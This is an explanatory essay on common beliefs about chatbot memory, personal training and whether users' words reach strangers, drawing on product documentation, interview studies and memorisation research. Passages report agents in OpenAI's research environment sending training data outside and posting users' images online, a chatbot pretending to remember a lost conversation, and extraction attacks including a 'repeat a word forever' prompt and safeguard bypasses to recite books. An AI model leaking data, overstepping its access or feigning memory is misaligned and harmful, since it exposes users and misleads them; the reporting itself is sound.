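The promises became more specific in 2026. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that the public test of Grok 4.20 began on 17 February, a second test version followed on 3 March, and Musk confirmed weekly upgrades on 18 March. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which the company collects users' feedback on a released version, trains on it, and compares the result with the old version before releasing it. Both are weak sources for what happens inside the company. A weekly upgrade also need not mean new weights, since new instructions or tools can improve a chatbot too.

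By the summer, Musk was saying that SpaceX planned to release an entirely new model every month in 2026, according to Sina's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 in early July under the company's new name, SpaceXAI, and BASENOR's *Grok in August 2026* (2026) dates Grok 4.6 to 12 August, about five weeks later. That is fast for the industry. Cursor's engineers wrote in 2025 that most companies released a new model every few months. Each release goes to Grok's users in general, and a person who corrects Grok in July would at best be one of millions of influences on the August version.

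SpaceXAI, which owns the mass-market chatbot Grok, has also bought Cursor, the company with the shortest well-documented retraining cycle. SpaceXAI says it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. Cursor's retraining method could plausibly spread to Grok, but the publicly announced schedule for Grok's models is still monthly.

### Models for one team or one person

As of December 2026, no mass-market chatbot is known to update its weights for individual users. In November, Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reported that the leading products personalise in other ways: ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

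The closest real counterpart to this belief is the work of a young company called Engram, whose founders want to train what a customer tells the model into its weights. When recruiting staff, Engram complains that current models forget a user's context as soon as the chat closes and do not learn from it. Co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin explain in *Memory and Continual Learning*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that they train a model for each team on the team's documents and conversations. They are working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, and are starting with teams because teams have more material than most individuals and keep it better organized. Biderman says every person's computer and phone would be a useful target "one day".

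Engram avoids storing a full copy of the model for every team by using adapters, small sets of extra weights that it trains for one customer. In a common type called LoRA, the company leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Many customers can then share one large model, each with a small file of their own. This removes much of the storage problem with personal weights, but someone still has to choose what to train on and check that each version works. Lin and Biderman acknowledge that it is hard to decide what the model should absorb and to keep up with facts that change.

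Personal AI sells individuals a subscription to a language model that it sets up separately for each user, who can choose which messages the model trains on. The company's guides mix talk of training with talk of adding memories, so they are weak evidence of how much the model's weights change. People buy this specialist product to get a model that learns from their messages, and ChatGPT is a different kind of product.

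*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) argues for highly personal models that would come even closer to what users imagine. These models rely on dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps taking small training steps on new text as it processes it. The correction about the library could then change the model's weights during the chat, and the user might get 2 p.m. in a new thread even without the correction in the context.

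## The belief that the chatbot remembers each user

A user who told ChatGPT in early 2023 that they were vegetarian had to say so again in the next chat. In late 2026, ChatGPT may well suggest meatless recipes in the next chat without a reminder, because the product has saved a note about the user's diet and inserted it into the conversation. The belief that the chatbot remembers each user was false when people formed it, but it has become true for many of them.

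Memory features took about two years to spread. Willison's article of May 2024 described one in ChatGPT. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, announced that Google's chatbot would start using relevant past chats in its replies from 13 February that year. Claude has been able to recall past conversations since the summer of 2025, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Syracuse University told its staff and students that Anthropic had extended memory to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, so someone who has never opened the settings may be correct in believing that the chatbot remembers them.

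A chatbot that uses saved information about a user can be said to remember that user, in the way that a doctor who reads a patient's file before each appointment remembers the patient. The doctor remembers well enough for most purposes, and few people would call it a misconception to say so. The model itself remembers nobody by a stricter standard, since everyone shares the same weights. Anthropic encourages the looser way of talking in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, where it says memory turns Claude into "a knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time".

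The belief is only partly right, because a chatbot's memory belongs to an account rather than a person. A partner who borrows the account may get suggestions based on its owner's tastes, and the chatbot can't draw on the owner's saved memories when the owner is signed out. ChatGPT also does not keep every detail. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of someone who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the remark into account, but OpenAI advises users to save anything they always want it to consider.

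### What the products write down

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are details that the user asked ChatGPT to keep or that the software picked out as useful. The older version of the feature stores them as a list of separate items. The newer version, which OpenAI calls improved memory, keeps a broader summary and updates it as the user's circumstances change. ChatGPT looks for personal context when this seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the whole history for every reply.

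Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next chat. People on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old conversations, and the search appears in the chat as a step with links to what it found.

By default, Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of Claude's memory. If the software classes the appointment with Dr Rossi as a health matter, Claude might therefore not save a note about it, although ChatGPT could save one from the same sentence. Users can choose to include sensitive topics, but Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Google, by contrast, warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its replies.

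Gemini's Memory feature produces what Google calls personalised insights from the chats in a user's saved activity. Users can also add instructions, and some can connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini checks for each prompt whether the instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. In October 2026 Google was releasing this fuller version as a test in most of the world, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Because of these differences, two people using Gemini in the same month could hold opposite beliefs about how much it knows about them and both be right.

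### How a note enters a new conversation

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives three examples of what a user might ask Gemini to save: they want vegetarian recipes, they don't own a car, and they teach English. Suppose a user has saved all three and asks in a new chat how to get to the coast on Saturday.

The product has to decide which notes to use. With a short list it could simply insert all of them. With a longer store, it needs some form of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the context window before the model writes. Anthropic names this as the method behind Claude's search of past chats. In a common version, the software converts the question and each note into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which it has learned to make similar for texts on similar subjects. It then compares the lists:

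$$\text{similarity}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

Here q is the list for the question and m is the list for one note. The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that a long list of large numbers gains no advantage. A score near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction. Say the note about the car scores 0.61, the recipes 0.22 and the teaching 0.15, and the product inserts anything above 0.5. The model then receives a context that looks roughly like this:

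1. The company's standing instructions.
2. "Saved information about the user: does not own a car."
3. "How do I get to the coast on Saturday?"

The user typed only the last of these. The model processes the note as it would any other text in its context, and a reply that begins with trains or buses becomes more likely. With invented percentages, the effect looks like this:

| Where someone asks | Personal information in the context | Chance that the reply begins with trains or buses |
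|---|---|---|
| New chat, memory on | The note about the car | 90% |
| New chat, memory off | None | 30% |
| Another person's account | None | 30% |

The same weights produce all three replies. But a user would see the same replies in the first and third rows if the company had trained a personal model for them, as two of the people interviewed in 2023 expected. The second row helps distinguish a note from a personal model, because a note is much easier to switch off than a change to the weights. If the user deletes the note and every other copy of the information that the product can reach, the chance should go back to 30%.

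Chatbots sometimes show users that a reply drew on remembered information. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory, though OpenAI says the list may leave out some of what shaped the answer. Google can label a reply as using "Your saved info" but says the label is occasionally wrong.

### What remains after a deletion

Many people would expect that deleting a conversation makes the chatbot forget it. This holds for some products and not for others:

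| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Notes made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |
| Deletes a note | The original chat still contains the information | The original chat remains, and a search on a paid plan could find it | The original chat remains until the user deletes it too |
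| Turns memory or personalisation off for one chat | A temporary chat creates no memories, and the user decides at the start whether it can use old ones | The chat neither uses nor adds notes, but a search from another chat can find it | The chat uses no personal information, but later chats can draw on it |

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any copy in the summary, files or connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. A button marked "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and turning it on again can produce new notes from them. Whatever the memory setting, OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

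Google tells users to remove a connected app's information from Gemini by deleting the chats that contain it and disconnecting the app, since Gemini could get it again from either one. If a user deletes an email at its source, Gemini's replies may not reflect the change until days later.

The rules also change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic described two versions of Claude's memory. The older version summarized the user's chats, updated the summary every 24 hours and removed anything that came from deleted conversations. The newer version keeps its notes even after the user deletes the conversation they came from. A user who had correctly learned in spring that deleting a chat cleared it from memory would have been wrong by autumn.

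Anthropic reversed a rule for workplaces over the same period. In August, an employer who turned off the new memory feature immediately erased every member's notes. By late November, the notes were kept for use if the employer turned memory back on, and members could not view or delete them while it was off. Users may understandably hold outdated beliefs about a feature whose rules change like this.

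### What 18 users thought memory was

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students. The researchers recruited them through online questionnaires and interviewed them in Chinese over video calls, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. They found four mental models but did not count how many people held each.

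Some participants thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. A doctoral student who studied combustion said that it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". This describes the context window well, and before memory features were added, it was true of the whole product. The belief led people to open a new chat when the old one got stuck on a bad instruction. That works when the problem is in the context, as it probably was for a design student whose chatbot kept changing code to fit their first request. It works less well when the problem is a saved note, which the product can also insert into the new chat.

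The researchers worry that people with this theory will confide more because they expect the conversation to vanish, but they did not test this. One of the two participants they quote for the theory also reported filtering out significant personal data before typing, which someone relying on the chat to vanish would have less reason to do.

Other participants thought that memory worked by training the model further. One described it as collecting new information on top of the original training data and "then conducting further training". Another wondered whether the company relabelled old chats and put them into the model, and feared that it had been training on the data from the start. These participants believed that any use of memory risked permanently changing a model that others would use. The researchers link this theory to greater worry about privacy but do not report that it led to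 any particular precaution.

A third group thought the software processes the conversation and keeps part of it. In the simplest version, the product adds the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is how a single chat works. One software engineering student thought memory was the model's own summary of the input. Another gave the most accurate account of the 18, in which the system analyses the conversation, extracts the points it needs and puts them in a separate "memory", which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work.

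These two understood the mechanism but were still uncomfortable with it. The first wanted no memory, with each request independent of the others, and erased identifying details from prompts. The second doubted that deleting a memory on the screen removed it from the company's database. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days, which partly supports that doubt but is no reason to assume that deletion never happens.

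The last group said that they did not understand memory. One participant did not know whether ChatGPT had such a feature, and another thought it meant uploading a document and getting answers that suited the user's preferences. Even an AI researcher had never used it. These participants did not behave in any characteristic way, but people who do not understand memory can make little use of its controls. Another participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

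The researchers clearly link only one precaution, starting a new chat, to one of their four models. They list the others separately, so matching those to beliefs means following one or two individuals through the quotations. The interviews show that some users combine these beliefs and behaviours, but they cannot show that the beliefs caused the behaviours. Because the participants were young and well educated, the sample probably understates how many users have no theory of memory at all.

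### What programmers' chats reveal

People also show what they expect by how they word a request. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* examines 450 conversations with possible misconceptions, drawn from 11,429 English-language chats that contained Python code. Users assumed that the chatbot remembered an earlier session in only eight of the 450, or just under 2%. In 221, they assumed that it could read a web page or another online source.

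The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from a free service without user accounts, where each chat started from nothing. An expectation of memory was therefore always mistaken there, and the researchers describe how five of the eight conversations went:

- One user had forgotten an instruction given to the chatbot earlier and asked for a reminder. The chatbot explained that it kept nothing from one interaction to the next.
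- Another asked whether it remembered their last conversation, learned that it did not, and moved on to a new task.
- A third wanted it to redo "the previous programming problem" with rounded answers. The chatbot asked for more detail without mentioning that it had no record of the problem.
- A fourth pasted in a script that "you and i were working on earlier". When the chatbot described the code in general terms, the user spent several messages insisting on a shared history that it did not have.
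- A fifth explained that their laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics. The chatbot played along and asked whether they would like to continue.

The reply in the last case is a form of false compliance. The chatbot had no physics conversation to continue, but its offer implied that it did, which could have left the user more convinced that it remembered. The chatbot plainly corrected only the first two users. Across all 450 conversations, the researchers detected an explicit refusal in 30.7%. Among the common misconceptions, refusals were most frequent for requests such as drawing a picture, where failure is obvious, and rarest where the chatbot could most easily fake success. Memory is easy to fake because the chatbot can pretend to remember in a single sentence.

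A low count in these logs is poor evidence that few people believed the chatbot remembered them, because the logs contain only what users' words presuppose. Someone who asks "Do you remember our last convo?" may believe the chatbot does or may be trying to find out, and a firm believer who never needed to mention an earlier chat would not be counted. The researchers also excluded people who mentioned a past conversation but pasted in the relevant parts, reasonably, because these people did not seem to expect the chatbot to recall it.

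Today, a programmer who tells ChatGPT about code they were working on earlier is making a reasonable request if memory is on. Before calling it a misconception, a researcher would need to know the product, the account and its settings, as well as the prompt.

### A private note and the shared model

The interviewees who mistook memory for training had the most consequential misunderstanding. A saved note affects replies on one account, and only while the product can access it. Training changes weights that many people use, and deleting a note afterwards does not undo the change. Someone who confuses the two may turn memory off and think they have opted out of training, or opt out of training and be surprised when the chatbot mentions their job in the next conversation.

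Confusing memory with training is understandable, partly because a saved memory can itself become training material. When the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts. A saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, so deleting only the chat may leave the remembered information available for training. The interviewee who feared that memory was used to train the model misunderstood what memory is, but the company could use it that way.

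Anthropic's terms are less explicit about notes. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user allows training, the company may use the entire conversation, including any content, custom styles and conversation preferences. The list does not mention memory entries, so it is unclear whether a note counts as part of a conversation once Claude has used it there. This matters little for most notes, because the user's permission already covers the original chat, which contains the same information. Anthropic excludes incognito chats from both memory and this kind of training.

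Google collects chat summaries and personalised insights, among other data, and may use them to improve its services, including its AI models. Turning off Gemini's Keep activity setting stops Google from training on a user's future chats, except those the user submits as feedback. It also keeps new chats out of the activity record that Memory draws on, so a user who opts out of training also stops supplying Memory with new conversations. ChatGPT and Claude have separate settings for memory and training, so their users can turn off one and keep the other.

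## The belief that your words enter the model and may reach strangers

Some users fear that what they type will turn up in somebody else's chat. One man told Zhang and colleagues that if the company trained on his input, ChatGPT might "use the data as an output for somebody else". Training can carry text from one account to another because all users share the same model weights, whereas a memory feature keeps a user's notes within their own account.

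Some users worried that ChatGPT would reuse their writing. One woman hesitated to show it her short stories, in case it took "inspiration" from them when writing for others or passed them off as its own work. Her beliefs were inconsistent, because she was also one of the two interviewees who expected ChatGPT to build a personal model for each user, which would have kept her stories from reaching others. A man with a paper under review feared that ChatGPT would pass on its key ideas before he could publish them.

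This man had seen something like it happen. He had typed a classmate's name with GitHub Copilot running, and Copilot filled in the classmate's school ID number. This is the best first-hand evidence in the interviews, but there are at least two possible explanations. Copilot's model was trained on public code, and a student project posted online could easily contain a list of names and IDs. Copilot also takes text from files that the programmer has open, so the number may have come from his own computer. In either case, the number would not have come from what another user typed into Copilot.

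Large employers acted on the same fear in 2023. Samsung's ban on chatbots is the example people usually give.

### What leaked at Samsung

On 1 May 2023, Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions to stop using ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) reports that staff had uploaded sensitive code. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that an engineer had pasted in source code to check it for errors, and that Samsung had until then allowed engineers to use ChatGPT to fix code. TweakTown lists at least three incidents, in which employees entered code from a confidential database, other code to optimise, and a recording of a meeting to turn into minutes.

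In these reports, "leak" refers to the upload of confidential material from Samsung to OpenAI. The Japan Times (2023) adds that it was unclear what the code contained. Nobody reported that OpenAI had trained on the material or that ChatGPT had shown any of it to another user. Samsung's memo raised that only as a possibility.

The memo also justified the ban on the grounds that data sent to a chatbot sits on another company's servers and is hard to retrieve or delete. Both problems arise as soon as the data is uploaded, and they would justify a ban even if models never memorised anything. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents considered such services a security risk. Taipei Times (2023) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup had banned or restricted chatbots in February, before Samsung did.

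The Samsung case is good evidence that employees paste secrets into chatbots, but it provides no evidence that a chatbot revealed them to other users. Whether it could have depends on what happens to the pasted code at each stage between a saved chat and a trained model.

### How a saved chat becomes training data

To select training data, OpenAI starts with its logs. Under its privacy policy, it collects prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services as "content". It first has to leave out chats that it may not train on, such as those of people who have opted out, and then chooses from the rest. Training on everything would be wasteful because millions of people ask for much the same things, so OpenAI presumably looks for chats that can improve the model, such as those with difficult tasks or poor replies.

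People read some of the chosen chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read a chat but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

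Software can then filter out spam, harmful material and duplicates. Removing duplicates also does a lot to protect privacy, because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data.

**Removal of identifiers.** OpenAI (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in training data. The public version detects eight kinds of text: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's demonstration, an employee called Maya Chen writes to a colleague about a product launch. The filter replaces both names, the launch date, a file number, her email address and her phone number with labels. The masked version still shows that a company is planning a rollout in the second quarter.

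On a corrected version of a standard test, Privacy Filter found 98.08% of the personal details, so it missed about 19 in every 1,000. Suppose a chat contains ten such details and the filter's mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is then

$$1-0.9808^{10}\approx 0.18$$

or nearly one chat in five. OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own work, which may do better, though real chats may also be harder than the test. The company warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and is "not an anonymization tool".

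Even a perfect filter of this kind would do little for the woman with the short stories, because she wants to protect the plot and the sentences, and neither counts as an identifier. It would also do little for Samsung's code, where it might mask a password and leave the rest unchanged.

**Use in training.** The company can train on a chat in more than one way. It can use the chat as an example, with the user's message as the input and a good reply as the output to imitate. In the usual form of this training, the error is

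$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x;\ \theta)$$

where x is the user's message, y is the reply and T is the number of tokens in the reply. The sum has a term for every token of the reply and none for the tokens of x. The training pushes the model to produce the reply, and it affects the model's ability to reproduce the user's own words only indirectly.

The company can also keep only the user's message and use it as a prompt for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new replies and is trained on their scores. The user's message is again only the input.

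Both methods give more protection to someone who asks a question than to someone who asks for an edit. If a writer pastes in a story and asks for better punctuation, the ideal reply repeats nearly the whole story, so her words become part of the text the model learns to produce. The same happens when an engineer asks for corrected code. Editing unpublished work is therefore a risky use of a chatbot, though the people who feared for theirs probably didn't know why.

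The delay between a chat and the release of a model trained on it can be two years, as at Anthropic, or a few hours, as at Cursor.

Users have no practical way to find out whether something they told a chatbot went into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't tell them whether a conversation was selected for training, which method used it, how many times the model trained on it or which release it influenced. The companies also don't publish how many personal details their filters miss in real chats.

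### What makes a model memorise

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) defines memorisation fairly strictly. It counts a passage as extractable if the model reproduces it word for word when given the text that came before it in the training data. The model always picks the most probable next token in this test, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling.

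A model can predict most sentences, such as the one about the appointment, from general patterns, but not a ten-digit phone number. It can lower its error on those digits only by storing something about that particular number. If it later produces the right digits, it has almost certainly memorised them, because a random guess would succeed once in ten billion tries.

One training step on the number usually changes the model only slightly, and later steps on other text may undo the change. If the number comes up again, training reinforces it. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that memorisation increased with the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model, and the amount of preceding text in the prompt. Someone who already has the first half of a confidential memo therefore has a much better chance of getting the second half than someone who asks at random.

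Early work showed that language models can reveal their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate large amounts of text, checked 1,800 passages that looked memorised and found that 604 came word for word from its training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some came from a single document, though they could appear many times within it. The largest GPT-2 model, for instance, had memorised web addresses that appeared at least 33 times in one document.

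In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues then extracted training data from ChatGPT. They told it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. Eventually it stopped and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including real people's contact details. They confirmed each passage by finding it in a large collection of public web text, so they could not have confirmed a private chat even if ChatGPT had produced one.

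### One copy against a hundred

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how strongly repetition matters. On average, their models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If r(n) is the rate for a sequence with n copies, this ratio fits

$$r(n)\approx r(1)\,n^3$$

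because ten cubed is 1,000. Suppose that a chatbot writes a billion replies a day and produces a certain once-seen sentence in one reply out of a trillion. Both figures are invented, and the step to 100 copies stretches the measured ratio, but the table gives an idea of the scale:

| Copies in the training data | Chance per reply | How often the sentence comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | About once in three years |
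| 10 | 1 in a billion | About once a day |
| 100 | 1 in a million | About 1,000 times a day |

A model can't store everything it trains on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has about eight billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of training text. A random ten-digit phone number takes up about 33 bits, so the model has room for many phone numbers but only a tiny share of its training text. What it memorizes depends largely on how often the text is repeated. The estimate for Llama is rough because Morris and colleagues worked with much smaller models.

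Deleting duplicates lowers the top rates in the table, but it works best on exact copies. If a writer shows a chatbot 20 drafts of the same story, simple deduplication may keep all of them because each is slightly different.

### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Recent work has moved from web text towards the later stages of training, where companies are most likely to use chats. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of training a model on programmers' code. The model was much less likely to memorise examples used for reinforcement learning than examples it trained on directly. But reinforcement learning usually did not erase what the model had already memorised.

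Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that some risk remains. They gave openly available models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn to continue from. The models often produced prompts and answers very close to those from their later training, including some used for reinforcement learning. Many differed from the originals in small details, and the researchers estimate that a search for near-identical wording would have missed at least 90% of what they found.

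This result weakens any reassurance based only on word-for-word tests. It also supports Zhang and colleagues' warning that, although some users think of their messages only as a sign of quality, the text of a prompt can still end up in a later model's replies. But Barbero and colleagues could check their results only because the developers had published the training data, which was mostly maths problems, instructions and similar material prepared for training. The results might differ for private conversations.

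The clearest recent figures for commercial chatbots are about books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get four systems from 2025 to recite novels. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing any. They recovered 4% from GPT-4.1. The safeguards clearly matter, and so does the choice of book. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the internet, while a story that one person pasted into one chat is at the other extreme.

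No major company appears to have published how often its chatbots reproduce text from other people's conversations, a figure that would settle the matter for users. OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people and removes identifiers "wherever possible", but neither measure gives a rate. Outside researchers can't calculate one either, because without the original conversation they can't tell a passage from a private chat from something the model made up.

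A company could offer a firmer guarantee through differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one piece of text can affect the resulting model. Google used it in 2025 for VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights. Adding one sequence of 1,024 tokens to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, plus a tiny fixed amount. If a stranger had a one in ten billion chance of getting somebody's phone number from a model trained without that sequence, the chance would still be below one in a billion if the sequence were included. Google found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That is a large loss of performance for a company competing to have the best chatbot, and none of the three companies says it trains its main chatbot entirely this way.

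### When the stored copy gets out

A conversation can also reach strangers without entering the model's weights, if someone gets access to the stored copy. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The titles came from the chat history, but anyone who saw an unfamiliar one could easily have concluded that the model was mixing users up.

Users sometimes share their conversations themselves. Zhang and colleagues examined 50,496 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension called ShareGPT between December 2022 and March 2023. Software flagged possible personal information in about 30,000 of them. The users may not have expected the extension's website to show their chats to the public. Researchers and open-source developers then trained other models on these conversations, so the users' words entered models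 that strangers use, though OpenAI did not put them there.

The stored copies that leaked in September 2026 were ones OpenAI was holding for training. The company disclosed the leak in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its public account of harm that its AI agents had caused to other organisations. Agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that most of the data did not come from users, but that OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so the sites did not advertise them, but anyone with the address could probably open the image.

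Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of training. Business data would have been included only if an administrator had opted in. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that OpenAI had stored the images in anonymised form to train its models. By 25 September, hosting companies had removed most of the images, but some were still online.

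OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, whether AI had generated them, or when the agents had posted them. According to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI strips metadata, names and other contact details from such data, which should make it difficult to trace an item to a user. People familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that this could leave identifying information behind. For example, a photo of a face or a prescription can identify someone even if the file has no name attached.

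The images show that data held for training can reach strangers, but not whether models memorise it. The agents copied files, which can happen without a model having learned anything from them. Fifty-three images is a very small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, although OpenAI was still reviewing older records and expected this to take months. An opt-out would have kept these images out of the training data, but it would not have helped the people whose chat titles appeared in 2023.

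### Which words are most at risk

The man who feared that his data could become output for somebody else was right that it is possible. How likely it is depends heavily on what he typed:

| What the user types | Risk that a model reproduces it | Risk from the stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday remark, sent once | Very low, and hard to tell from invented text | Usually minor, unless the chat identifies the user |
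| A phone number or ID, sent once | Low, because filters catch most and one copy rarely sticks | Serious if a filter misses it |
| The same signature or template, pasted into many chats | Higher, because the copies add up | Serious if it contains private details |
| An unpublished story or paper | Low for one version, higher after many edits | Serious, because a filter leaves the text intact |
| Confidential source code | Low for one version, higher if a whole team pastes it | Serious, as Samsung feared |

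People are least likely to think of the third row. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to polish 200 emails, each with the same phone number in the signature. If the company selected all of them, a filter that caught 98.08% of phone numbers would miss about four copies on average. But the misses would probably cluster, because a filter that fails to recognise an unusual format once is likely to fail every time. It could therefore miss none of the 200 copies or nearly all of them.

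A stranger who did receive the number might not know it was real. One woman told Zhang and colleagues that she was not worried about her input reaching other people because "they can't judge if it's fake information". That is a fair point about phone numbers, since chatbots also invent them. It is less reassuring for working source code or a good plot, which a stranger could use regardless of who wrote it.

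The short-story writer's fear of becoming "inspiration" for others is the hardest to assess. Lin argues that publishers' rules on AI focus too much on near-verbatim copying and too little on uncredited paraphrase and borrowed structure. Research on memorisation has much the same gap, because a word-for-word test would miss an unusual plot twist that a model reused in different sentences. One story among trillions of tokens probably has very little influence on a model's plots or structure, but nobody has measured this for users' chats.

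If someone types a secret once, the stored copy of the chat is a more realistic danger than the model. A contractor who reads the chat or anyone who opens a leaked file sees the actual words. The model would have to memorise them from a single example and then produce them for someone who recognised what they were.

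## The belief that nothing typed is kept or used

Some users don't worry about the stored copy of a chat because they think there isn't one. This belief is plausible for several reasons. With memory off, every new chat starts blank, and a chatbot may well say it has no record of last week's conversation. Willison's description of the model as stateless seems to confirm the belief. A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the screen at once, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, even OpenAI's support staff can't restore it.

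Some people who pay for a chatbot expect the company not to train on their chats. Many free services make money from their users' data, so people can reasonably suppose that a subscription removes the need to do so.

The belief is correct for a few customers. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can get a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which the company never logs their prompts or the replies, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Until autumn 2025, Claude users who believed their chats weren't used for training were also usually right, because Anthropic trained on their chats only if they had opted in.

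### From a forgetful model to a forgetful company

Most users who hold this belief mistakenly assume that if the model doesn't keep a conversation, the company doesn't either. A stateless model has to receive the conversation again for every reply, so something outside the model has to store it. ChatGPT's saved chats are stored on OpenAI's servers, which is why a user can start a conversation on a phone and finish it on a laptop.

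Deletion can also mislead users, because a chat disappears from the screen before OpenAI erases it. OpenAI schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, and files that the user saved separately stay until the user deletes those too. OpenAI keeps some material longer. Its *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version) gives the examples of content that led to a ban and data that the company must keep because of a subpoena. OpenAI also keeps a record of the deletion request to prove that it complied.

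For users who allow training, the policy makes an exception to deletion for chats already separated from the account. Someone who opts out before typing anything should therefore get a more complete deletion later, though few people are likely to know this.

Companies do delete some conversations. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, complain in a court filing that the company destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or had held with the history setting off. This is some of the best evidence of deletion because the publishers wanted to use the conversations in their case and had every reason to look for surviving copies.

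Paying for a personal plan makes less difference to training than subscribers might expect. OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans have the same training default as its free plan, and Anthropic likewise treats its paid Pro and Max plans as consumer accounts. The exemption from training applies to business products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise. But an employer with a business account may be able to read what its employees type, because OpenAI's policy allows the account's administrators to access its content. An employee who wants to keep something private from an employer may therefore be better off with a personal account.

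### The rules for ChatGPT and Claude

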